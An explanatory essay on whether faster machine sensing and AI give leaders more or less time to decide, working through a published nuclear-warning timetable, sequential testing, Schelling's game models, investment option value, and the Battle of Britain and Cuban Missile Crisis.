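# Does faster machine sensing give people more time to decide, or less?

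## What happens between detection and decision

Machine sensing is the use of instruments and computers to detect events and identify them. Radars track aircraft and missiles, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and trading systems react to prices faster than a person can read them. Armed forces have recently added artificial intelligence (AI), much of it to sort through more sensor data than human analysts could manage. People who build or buy this equipment often defend its speed by arguing that when the machine finishes sooner, the people in charge have longer to think.

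Faster machine sensing sometimes gives people more time to decide. In other cases, they decide earlier, or in more of a hurry than they would have with slower equipment. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the time each step takes, because "faster" can describe the sensor, the analysis, the order or the weapon, and a minute saved at one step is not necessarily available at another. A warning of a ballistic missile attack on the United States is a convenient example because the sequence is short and outside analysts have published estimates of how long most of the steps take.

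### From launch to order

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute public timetable for reaching that order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, assumed a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about half an hour to arrive, and counted minutes from their launch.

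At about minute 1, infrared sensors on US satellites detect the hot plume from the rockets, which burn for four to seven minutes after launch. Processing follows at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations receive the satellite data and send the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Omaha (which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces), and the command centre at the Pentagon.

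Warning teams then check the signal, and by minute 4 they must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. That leaves them about three minutes, a figure that also appears in a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017). They also consider whether an attack makes sense given what is going on in the world. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, that a warning counts as a viable threat only if two independent sources working on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, agree.

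The radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles and don't pick up ICBMs until roughly ten minutes into the flight. In Blair's timetable, their confirmation arrives between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating.

Briefing starts before that. If confidence is medium or high, officers spend minutes 4 to 9 notifying the president and connecting whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join the conference as the evidence becomes clearer, but that in a massive surprise attack the officers would probably bring in the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and their consequences. Planners have already written those responses in a book that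 travels with the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for quick decisions, and one former military aide compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

Blair allots minutes 10 to 17 to the president's choice. The president may pick an option from the book, ask for a different one, or wait to see what lands.

Transmission begins when the president tells the Pentagon which option to carry out. Officers there demand a code that proves the president's identity, turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and broadcast it. In Blair's timeline, this is finished by minute 20. Launch crews then take about two minutes to compare codes and to aim and unlock the missiles. In each squadron of 50 missiles, two of the five crews are enough to fire. The ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and nobody can recall them. The first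 Russian warheads explode from minute 27.

### Counting the minutes

The choice has a deadline well before the warheads arrive, and one can find it by working backwards. Start at minute 27. Take off five minutes for the missiles to leave, two for the crews and three for confirming and sending the order, and the answer is minute 17. That is the last useful moment: the latest time at which an order can still have its intended effect, after allowing for sending it and carrying it out. Call it *L*. Three other quantities eat into the time before it:

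- *d*, the time until a sensor detects the event;
- *p*, the time for processing, which here covers everything needed to turn a raw signal into an assessment in front of the person who decides, briefing included;
- *v*, verification time, which people spend checking whether the machine's output is right.

Whatever remains is deliberation time, *D*:

*D* = *L* − (*d* + *p* + *v*)

Suppose *L* is 20 minutes after the event, detection takes 2 minutes, processing 4 and verification 4. Then *D* = 20 − (2 + 4 + 4) = 10 minutes. If better software cuts processing from 4 minutes to 1 and nothing else changes, *D* becomes 20 − (2 + 1 + 4) = 13 minutes. The people deciding gain all three minutes, which is the benefit advocates of faster sensing have in mind.

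In Blair's timetable, *L* is 17, *d* is 1, and processing and verification together run from minute 1 to minute 10, so *D* is 7 minutes. Warning time, the interval between detecting the missiles and their arrival, is 26 minutes, but the president has only 7 of them to decide.

Of the nine minutes between detection and the end of the briefing, only about three go to analysing and judging sensor data. The other six go to reaching people and talking to them. On these figures, even if AI made the analysis instant and people trusted it completely, it would free about three minutes, because faster analysis wouldn't help reach people sooner. Software might still shorten the briefing. Chambers and colleagues found that in the most urgent cases the president would probably learn the situation by voice or video call, without the visual aids that officials have for events such as hurricanes. They reported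 that work on a display tool had begun.

Other published estimates of the president's time run from two minutes to twelve. Much of the spread could come from where each author starts the clock:

- Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing options. A president who refused to start deliberating until the radars had reported, at minute 15 in the worst case, would have two minutes left on Blair's timetable.
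- Ronald Reagan, in a memoir passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, wrote of six minutes.
- Analysts whose estimate appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) say less than ten, but that has to cover absorbing the information and reviewing the options as well as deciding. The same stretch in Blair's timetable, minutes 9 to 17, is eight minutes long.
- An issue brief from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, quotes a figure of "at most twelve minutes". Counting from minute 4, when officers can first alert the president, Blair's timetable would give thirteen.

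So the figures differ less, and are less independent, than they seem. Knight-Boyle cites the Congressional Research Service for her "less than ten minutes" and Blair for several of her timings of individual steps. Much of the public arithmetic relies on Blair, who is well informed, but the operational details that would settle the matter are secret. Small changes in the inputs also matter. Knight-Boyle says the Pentagon could send the order in one minute, while Blair allows three, and that difference alone would raise *D* from 7 to 9.

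Flight time matters more than any of this. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair put it at 30 minutes for missiles from the other side of the planet and 15 for those from submarines stationed nearby. With 15 minutes, and every step as slow as in the timetable above, *L* would fall at minute 5 and the briefing would end at minute 10, so *D* would be negative. Unless officers rushed or skipped steps, the silo missiles would still be in the ground when the warheads hit. Europe has even less time. The Independent puts the flight from the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad to London at about six minutes.

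However, a short flight does not always mean an early deadline, because each order has its own *L*. The minute-17 deadline applies only to firing the silo missiles before they are destroyed, the option behind the policy of launch on warning. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so their missiles do not have to be launched before the attack lands. Blair puts the first US submarine launches at minutes 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have begun to explode. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a six-minute flight from Kaliningrad limits a prime minister's chance of reaching shelter much more than the country's ability to retaliate.

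Chambers and colleagues make this criticism of all timetables like Blair's. They write that a president can always wait and gather more information, though waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off. They also object to drawing the process as a straight line, because leaders would go back and forth between asking what is happening and asking what to do about it, and new information would keep changing the options. Blair's own timetable supports them, since radar confirmation and deliberation overlap in it. The formula adds up the steps as if each started only when the one before it ended, so it roughly accounts for the total time but poorly describes how people on a conference call would deliberate. When checking and deliberating overlap, *D* understates the time people have, but they spend part of that time not knowing whether the warning is true.

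### More time, an earlier decision, a hurried one

*D* is the time available, which may differ from the time people use. People arguing about machine speed often confuse the two. If processing in the invented example is cut from 4 minutes to 1, the checked assessment is ready at minute 7 instead of minute 10. The table compares the original case with three invented examples of what the leaders might then choose to do.

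| Case | Assessment ready (minute) | Decision made (minute) | Minutes spent deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| More time to deliberate | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| Earlier decision, same care | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Earlier and more hurried | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The software and the available time, 13 minutes, are the same in the last three rows. The leaders use the saved time to think only if they wait until minute 20. If they decide at minute 17, they take as much care as before but give up three minutes in which new evidence, such as a radar report, could have arrived. If they decide at minute 12, they use less than half of the available time.

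A decision can also become more hurried without being made any earlier. Suppose the people checking the output trust the new software less than the old, and so spend 11 minutes checking it instead of 4. The assessment is then ready at minute 14. The deadline is still minute 20, so *D*, the time left to decide, shrinks to 6 minutes.

None of these results is good or bad in itself. Chambers and colleagues distinguish two opposite kinds of miscalculation under time pressure: acting on a false or misunderstood warning, and failing to act in time when acting would have helped. An earlier decision makes the second less likely. They also say that relieving time pressure is a means to better decisions, not an end in itself. They list four remedies: adding time, using the available time better, making a prompt decision less necessary, and removing the option of deciding so fast. In the terms used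 here, making a prompt decision less necessary means moving *L*, which doesn't require changing any sensors.

### What Strategic Command and its critics say about AI

At a military intelligence conference in Omaha in October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called for bringing AI into the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders (Breaking Defense, 2024). He said AI can help give leaders more "decision space" and that advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently" (*AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He added that AI must never make the decisions itself.

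The magazine quotes only the words "decision space" and ties them to keeping the nuclear enterprise secure. It gives no number of minutes and does not say which step would get shorter, so the phrase may not mean more time to deliberate. The command's 2025 posture statement, its yearly testimony to Congress, is more specific about the tasks. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the command calls AI "central" to modernising the system and lists data collection and processing, faster sharing with allies and better decision support, with human judgement still final. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine readings from different sensors to confirm threats sooner and reduce false alarms (reports of attacks that are not happening). Yet their summary of what the command hopes to gain refers to "quicker decisions", which the table above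 lists separately from more room to decide.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) state the hopeful claim more precisely than Cotton did. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, they write that AI could process large volumes of live data much faster to detect an attack, "potentially giving decision makers more time to respond". But they also warn that relying more heavily on AI may lead to more false alarms.

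Their employer, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has also published the critics' claim. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, SIPRI (2025) says that military AI outside the nuclear forces "may compress decision-making timelines", which could raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. It accepts that AI may reduce the time needed to detect a threat, but worries that the same tools push leaders to react faster. The Global Challenges Foundation warns more strongly that leaders might feel compelled to authorise responses "before fully understanding the situation".

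Cotton is talking about machines inside the nuclear command system, while SIPRI is talking mostly about machines outside it. The hopeful claim is that *p* will fall. The critics say that *L* will come sooner if AI speeds up the fighting, and they are also concerned about leaders who stop deliberating before they have to. The hopeful claim and the critics' claims can all be true. In the invented example, suppose software cuts *p* from 4 minutes to 1, while faster weapons and faster opponents move *L* from 20 minutes to 14. *D* is then 14 − (2 + 1 + 4) = 7 minutes, three fewer than before.

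## Why faster evidence can bring a decision forward

Faster machine sensing gives leaders more time to decide only if they go on deliberating after the evidence is in, and they may have reasons not to. By the 1980s, statisticians, nuclear strategists and economists had worked out several of these reasons, mostly while studying other problems. An organisation that acts once the evidence reaches a set strength will act sooner if the evidence arrives sooner. Earlier warning can also make possible a more urgent response, which has an earlier deadline. Where two sides are watching each other, each may move early because it expects the other to. However, a result from the economics of investment is that waiting is often better when an act cannot be undone and better information is coming soon.

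### A fixed standard of evidence

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a minute, and someone has to judge from the readings whether an attack is under way. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed an efficient method for such problems, the sequential probability ratio test. For each reading, the tester calculates how much more likely that reading is if the attack is real than if it isn't, and multiplies a running product by that ratio. The tester declares an attack if the product rises above an upper limit, dismisses the alarm if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. The upper limit is a decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which a person or system acts instead of waiting.

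*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A tester who fixes the number of tosses in advance needs 280 to keep both kinds of error at 5%. Wald's test stops as soon as the evidence strongly favors one hypothesis, so it needs only about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low can need fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, a result that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates. The test is slowest when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, the average rises to about 235 tosses, and the tester calls it biased about half the time.

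Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, β the chance of missing a real attack, and *I* the average number of nats per reading when the attack is real. The average number of readings needed to reach a verdict on a real attack is then roughly

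*N* = [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / *I*

*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) uses this formula as a benchmark for the smallest number of patients a drug trial could need. For a hypothetical sensor with both error rates set at 1% and *I* at 0.5 nats, the upper limit is odds of 99 to 1, or about 4.6 nats. The numerator is then 4.5, so *N* is about nine readings. These take nine minutes at one reading a minute, or 54 seconds at ten a minute.

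The true average is slightly higher because the last reading usually carries the total past the limit. Statisticians call this overshoot, and it means that Wald's usual limits don't guarantee the intended error rates, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. The overshoot is too small to affect the comparison between a slow sensor and a fast one.

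If these readings are part of the processing time *p*, the faster sensor adds about eight minutes to *D*, the time left to deliberate. But an organisation whose rule is to act once the odds reach 99 to 1 will act eight minutes sooner and be no surer than before, even if nobody panics or feels pressured.

The organisation could instead use the faster readings to make its decisions more accurate, which takes relatively few extra readings. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) shows that the average time to a decision grows logarithmically as the error rate falls. In the invented example, each tenfold cut in both error rates requires about 4.6 more readings. Error rates of one in 10,000 take about 18 readings, and one in a million takes about 28. With ten readings a minute, the organisation could make errors 10,000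 times rarer and still decide six minutes earlier than before.

A warning system with a faster sensor may need a stricter test just to keep false alarms from becoming more frequent, because it starts a new test as soon as it finishes the last one. With a 1% error rate, a slow sensor that takes nine minutes per test runs 160 tests on a day without an attack and raises 1.6 false alarms on average. A sensor ten times faster runs 1,600 tests and raises 16. To get back to 1.6, its operators would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% per test. The fast sensor would then take about 14 readings, or 1.4 minutes, to confirm a real attack, which is still much faster than the slow sensor.

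This assumes that each reading provides new evidence. Readings from one sensor taken seconds apart tend to share their errors. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a rocket plume, it will still look like one six seconds later. Suppose the slow readings were independent, but any two of the fast ones have a correlation of 0.1 (another invented figure). If the errors follow a normal distribution, *n* fast readings provide 0.5*n*/(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) nats on average. Nine of them provide only 2.5 nats. Reaching 4.5 takes 81 readings, or 8.1 minutes, so almost all of the gain in speed is lost. The total can never exceed 5 nats however long the sensor runs, so the sensor cannot achieve error rates of one in 10,000.

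Designers who overlooked the correlation would do worse than that, because their system would still stop after nine readings and report odds of about 90 to 1 when the evidence justified about 12 to 1. Adding a second sensor with different errors would help more than making the first one faster. This is a good argument for the American rule that Chambers and colleagues describe, which requires two sources that work on different physical principles.

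### A sensor that creates its own deadline

Earlier detection can also leave people less time to decide, by making possible a response that takes longer to carry out. For example, a town on a river might have a gauge that gives five hours' warning of a flood. In that time people can only move upstairs, which takes half an hour, so the mayor has four and a half hours to decide. A new gauge further upstream gives twelve hours' warning, which is long enough to evacuate the town by road. But the evacuation takes eight hours, so the mayor has only four hours to decide whether to order it, and must rely on a much earlier and rougher forecast.

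The same thing can happen in the base example from the previous section, where faster software raised *D* from 10 minutes to 13. If the quicker warning also allows a response that leaders must order by minute 15 instead of minute 20, then *D* = 15 − (2 + 1 + 4) = 8 minutes, less than with the slow software.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described the military version in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). American planners hoped that radar and infrared satellites would give them the few minutes needed to get missiles and bombers off the ground before Soviet weapons destroyed them. Those minutes made launch on warning possible. A force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an attack, Schelling wrote, but it "poses an awful choice whenever we think we have warning". Leaders must either launch at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait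 and risk losing the force.

An extra option does no harm as long as the old one is still there and still as good. The mayor can then ignore the road and send everyone upstairs as before. But warning and protection compete for the same money, as Schelling pointed out. A government that buys radars instead of hardened silos or submarines may have nothing left to fire if it waits.

Preparing to act can create a deadline too. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted by the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling considers a missile that takes fifteen minutes or an hour to fuel and cannot stay fuelled for long. If leaders fuel it as a precaution after an early warning, they soon have to fire it or let it become less ready than if they had never fuelled it. Solid-fuelled missiles arrived soon enough to prevent most of this problem, but bombers had a similar one. A bomber that took off on a warning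 and was recalled came home short of fuel, with a tired crew, to a base where it was an easy target.

### Fear of the other side

Schelling also gave the classic account of how two sides that both prefer peace might frighten each other into a fight. It appeared in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to.

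When Schelling modelled this as a game, the spiral of suspicion disappeared. He scored peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident. If that chance is 20% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance passes 50%, and an attack is then certain. Below 50%, thinking about what the other side fears adds nothing to the original danger.

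He restored the spiral by giving each side an imperfect warning system, which might mistake a seagull for an aircraft or the reverse. Without spending more, a side can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. So a side that grows more worried lowers its decision threshold and becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own threshold.

In Wald's test, the lower threshold also means an earlier decision. If the invented organisation tolerates false alarms 10% of the time instead of 1%, it needs only about four and a half readings to confirm a real attack instead of nine. How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack goes up by half a percentage point for every point the other's goes up. A shock that adds one point to the first side's chance then ends up adding 1.3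 points to it and 0.7 to the other. If the reaction is 0.9 instead of a half, the final increases are 5.3 and 4.7 points. (These figures are invented too.)

The two sides would gain from agreeing to be less jumpy, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radars but can't see how sure of an attack the people watching the radars will insist on being. In one version of the game, where the sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems, Schelling found that both would do best with no warning system at all. That result holds only if the war isn't worth winning, and he didn't treat every improvement in warning as harmful. If the other side becomes harder to surprise, a first strike gains less, which is a reason to be more careful about launching one by mistake.

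The warning systems in this game differ in reliability but not in speed, because the game has no clock. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole model timing in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), where two competing firms can adopt a new technology whose cost is falling. Both would like to wait until it is cheaper, but the first to adopt earns more until the second follows. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) explains that the first firm adopts when leading and following are worth the same, which is earlier than it would choose if it had no rival to worry about.

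An invented example shows what happens when both sides get faster. Two mining companies are studying the same district. Each can buy one plot and can't resell it. The company that moves first gets the better plot, and it chooses better if it has more evidence by then. The second company gets 4 points whenever it moves. If both bid at the same time, they drive up the price, and each does worse than if it had gone first or second.

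| Minute of the first purchase | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for going first, slow sensors | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Points for going first, fast sensors | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

A company guaranteed to go first would wait until minute 10 with either kind of sensor. Now suppose both companies have slow sensors and one plans to buy at minute 10. Its rival does better by buying at minute 8, which earns it 8 points instead of 4. Expecting this, the first company would rather buy at minute 6, and the same reasoning leads back to minute 4, where going first is worth no more than going second. If both companies have fast sensors, it leads back to minute 2. Each company gets 4 points in both cases, so the faster sensors only make the purchase earlier.

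The result depends on both companies being fast. If only one were, it could wait until just before minute 4 and collect nearly 7 points, because its slow rival would not want to buy first any earlier than that. How soon a company has to buy depends on how early its rival would be willing to. Both companies also buy earlier when the second buyer gets fewer points. If the second buyer got 2 points instead of 4, even two slow companies would buy at minute 2.

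Traders racing to react to the same price are in a similar position. In other settings, the model's assumptions may fail: that a move cannot be taken back, that the rival sees it at once and, most importantly, that going first brings an advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if this advantage is small enough, the firms can also settle on waiting and adopting late. Schelling made a related point in *Arms and Influence*. He thought the First World War might have begun very differently if the continental powers had been islands, because the technology of 1914 would then have favoured the defender and nobody would have needed to rush an army to the frontier.

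### What waiting is worth

Economists who study investment start from the opposite question of why a sensible firm would put off a project that looks profitable today. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 on average, so the firm should wait.

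The extra $86 is the gain from learning minus the cost of delay. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, the project would be worth about $273, so the delay costs about $27. Learning the price before committing adds about $114. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified the value of learning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where the irreversible act is building on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment measures the net gain from being able to postpone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they differ. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning once the land has been preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's is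 the net value of preserving it. The net value is the relevant one for someone deciding under time pressure because it includes the cost of delay.

Both sides of that debate agree that waiting is worthwhile only if one learns something from it. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) turned this into a rule that one should commit only if the loss from delay is greater than the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the chance that the next information will reveal it.

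Under this rule, faster sensing can *postpone* a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an irreversible act would lose 100 points if it was mistaken, and that the next radar report has a 10% chance of revealing the mistake. Waiting for the report is then worth 10 points. If each minute of delay loses 4 points, it is better to act now when the report is five minutes away, a loss of 20 points, but better to wait when a faster radar can report in one minute, a loss of only 4. Once the last useful report is in, this reason for waiting disappears. As Bernanke noted, uncertainty that will not shrink soon has no effect on the decision, however large it is.

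Officials have often treated hurricane preparation as a single choice based on the current chance of a strike. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) criticizes this approach for ignoring the value of waiting for a better forecast. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) estimates that value from the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2014 to 2018. In some regions where officials must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, every six hours cut from that lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Carrying out the decision faster makes this possible because it moves *L* later, so officials can use a forecast they would otherwise have received too late.

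### When each effect wins

A fixed threshold matters most where an organisation has written it into software or procedures and nobody reconsiders it when the sensors improve. Its effect is also the easiest to reverse, because a much stricter threshold requires only a few more readings. A stricter threshold will not help if the readings share the same errors, or if a rival will take advantage of even a short delay.

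A new deadline matters when the urgent option is much better than the slower ones and expires before the next useful report. If the report comes first, people can read it and still take the urgent option. If a slower response is nearly as good, missing the early deadline does little harm. For this reason, Schelling's main recommendation in 1960 was that the United States spend money on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, so that leaders would not have to rely on warning.

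Adding a rival to Bernanke's rule lets us weigh the danger of an attack against the value of waiting. In the same invented example, waiting one minute for the radar report gains 10 points and loses 4. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the other side attacks during that minute, and that being caught unprepared would lose another 300 points. The expected loss from waiting rises from 4 points to 19, so acting at once looks better. If the force could survive the attack and being caught would lose only 50 points, the expected loss from waiting would be 6.5 points, and leaders should wait for the report.

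The 5% would probably fall as well. An opponent who knows that the other side can safely wait has less reason to expect a sudden attack, and so less reason to launch one. Schelling called this "double security". For this reason he was willing to defend keeping some bombers permanently in the air, even if this caused more accidents. With part of the force safe, an accident or an ambiguous radar echo would put less pressure on leaders to go to war.

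Competing firms sometimes wait rather than rush, even though they have no second-strike force to fall back on. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two competitors in a market that grows unpredictably. When demand is volatile enough, waiting becomes so valuable that both firms hold off and invest together at the date that is best for society. When demand is steadier and the market's growth rate is well below the interest rate, they do not invest at the best time.

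## Cases in which early detection gave leaders more time

Governments have sometimes used early detection as its advocates hope, by waiting longer and making better decisions. Radar gave British fighter controllers about twenty minutes' warning of German air raids in 1940. Aerial photographs gave President Kennedy most of a week to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. American intelligence gave Ukraine and its partners about four months' warning of the Russian invasion of February 2022, though several of those governments used little of that time.

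### Radar and the Battle of Britain

Chain Home, a line of radar stations on the British coast, cost about £10 million, detected aircraft up to 120 miles away and gave roughly 20 minutes' warning, according to Lynch (2019) in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*. The range and warning time don't quite match, because a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour takes 29 minutes to cover 120 miles. Hugh Dowding (1946) put the average range at about 80 miles in *The Battle of Britain*, his official despatch as head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command. The same bomber would cover 80 miles in 19 minutes, so Lynch's warning time is about right for an ordinary raid.

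The stations reported to a filter room at Dowding's headquarters, north of London. Neighbouring stations often picked up the same aircraft, so the filter room staff merged duplicate reports. They also tried to tell German formations from British ones, which Dowding called the hardest and most important part of their work. They then telephoned the tracks to several operations rooms at once, where plotters moved counters across a map. According to a 1937 report that DeGering quotes in *Radar Contact*, each local headquarters needed one position per minute for each raid. Plotters removed the counters after 15 minutes so that nobody would act on an old position.

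*The Radar Wall That Won the Battle of Britain*, a popular account on MiGFlug's commercial site, puts the time from detection to take-off at about four minutes. If that is right, about 15 minutes remained before the raid reached the coast. The fighters needed much of that time to climb, so nobody had long to decide.

Radar let controllers know more by the time they had to decide whether to send up fighters. Without it, they would have had to keep fighters in the air all day in case a raid came. World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* quotes Wing Commander Max Aitken as saying that Britain had too few aircraft and pilots to do this. With radar, most pilots could wait on the ground. Those at "Readiness" could take off in five minutes and those at "stand-by" in two, so moving a squadron from "Readiness" to "stand-by" let controllers wait three minutes longer before ordering it up.

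Late in the battle, the Germans flew many raids at extreme heights. The warning system missed a good number of these or reported them too late for fighters to climb and intercept. Dowding had to bring back standing patrols at about 16,000 feet, which he said "cut at the roots" of a system meant to keep aircraft on the ground until needed. This is unusually good evidence that early warning had allowed the fighters to wait on the ground, because the same force was fighting the same enemy within the same few months. Haynes, a publisher, says interception rates above 90% were not uncommon by the end of the battle, compared with about 30% a few months earlier in France, where there was no such control system. But the squadrons in France were also retreating from one airfield to another, so radar and the control rooms don't explain the whole difference.

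Dowding's staff also split some decisions into stages. When a raid came within 20 minutes' flight of a district, they sent a private caution to its police and fire stations. They ordered the sirens only if the raid still threatened the district about five minutes later. At night, docks and factories got a separate signal to put out their lights, so they could keep working until the last minute.

Delegation saved time too. Dowding thought it impossible to run the fighting from one room, so headquarters identified the raids, regional groups chose how many fighters to send, and smaller sectors guided them. Keith Park, who commanded the group in the south-east, usually sent squadrons up in pairs when time was short, because assembling four took too long and a stronger force was no use if it arrived after the bombers had. In late October, a neighbouring group sent ten large formations to help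 him. Nine found no enemy and the tenth shot down one aircraft, though the Germans were sending only fighters by then, and Dowding noted that big formations had sometimes done very well.

The Germans could easily see the 350-foot radar towers, and in May 1939 they sent an airship full of radio receivers to investigate. It recorded only static. DeGering writes that during the battle the Germans still believed local radio stations were directing the British fighters. They bombed the radar stations and damaged three badly, but put none permanently out of action. They also learned to exploit the British response. Some formations gathered over France, turned back before the English coast, and returned half an hour later as the defending fighters were landing.

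The deadline depended on the bombers' speed and the time British fighters took to climb, and the Germans couldn't do much to change either. Mistakes also did fairly little harm. Dowding admitted that radar estimates of a raid's size could be wrong by 300 or 400%. On 15 August, operators in the north reported about 30 aircraft when more than 100 were coming. The pilots who went up saw the error, and the controller sent more squadrons. Lynch thinks the Germans might have failed even without Chain Home, but that they would probably have destroyed more fighters on the ground and dropped more bombs on cities.

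### Six days in October 1962

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Kennedy at 8:45 on the morning of the 16th, and the president's advisers met three hours later, according to notes with the meeting's transcript at the JFK Library. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that he saw only what looked like a cleared field in the photographs and took the experts' word for the rest.

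At first, he wrote, most of the group thought an air strike was the only option. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the meeting that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, since nobody could promise to destroy them all before one was launched. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, argued that a quick attack might let the Soviets back off, while a public confrontation would force them to retaliate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, agreed the same day to recommend a surprise attack. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* record a briefing that an all-out effort could make the sites operational within 24 hours.

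In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, officials found it difficult to say whether any missile was ready yet. The air strike therefore had a deadline, but the advisers did not know when it was and had some reason to fear it was the next day. McNamara said the air force could attack within hours if it had to, although the Chiefs would prefer days.

By Wednesday McNamara had become the strongest advocate of a naval blockade, which he described as limited pressure that they could increase later. New photographs that day showed more sites, but the missiles were now expected to be ready in as little as a week. By Thursday night a majority favoured the blockade, but there was no longer a majority as soon as the president began asking questions, and some people who had arrived wanting an air attack left wanting to do nothing. On Friday the two camps wrote out their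 plans in full, exchanged them, and criticised each other's. Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday afternoon and announced it on Monday evening, the 22nd, more than six days after Bundy had told him about the photographs.

The delay weakened the case for an air strike. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, intelligence officials thought that 8 to 12 missiles were operational by Sunday, when the president met General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike. The military expected to destroy at best 90% of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60% of those on the island, so a strike would probably have destroyed just over half of the total at most. By the test McNamara had set on Tuesday, the last useful moment for an air strike had passed while the advisers were still talking. They could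 take that long only because a blockade had a later deadline. Kennedy also valued the blockade because he could still move on to stronger measures if it failed, which is the advantage economists describe when they put a value on waiting.

In a *Television and Radio Interview* that December (American Presidency Project, 1962), Kennedy said that if he had had to act within the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen "as prudently". His brother thought that a decision in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". Both men had reasons to praise their choice, and his brother's memoir isn't reliable on every detail. It puts a visit by the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on the Wednesday, while Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, says on the tape that Gromyko had asked for Thursday.

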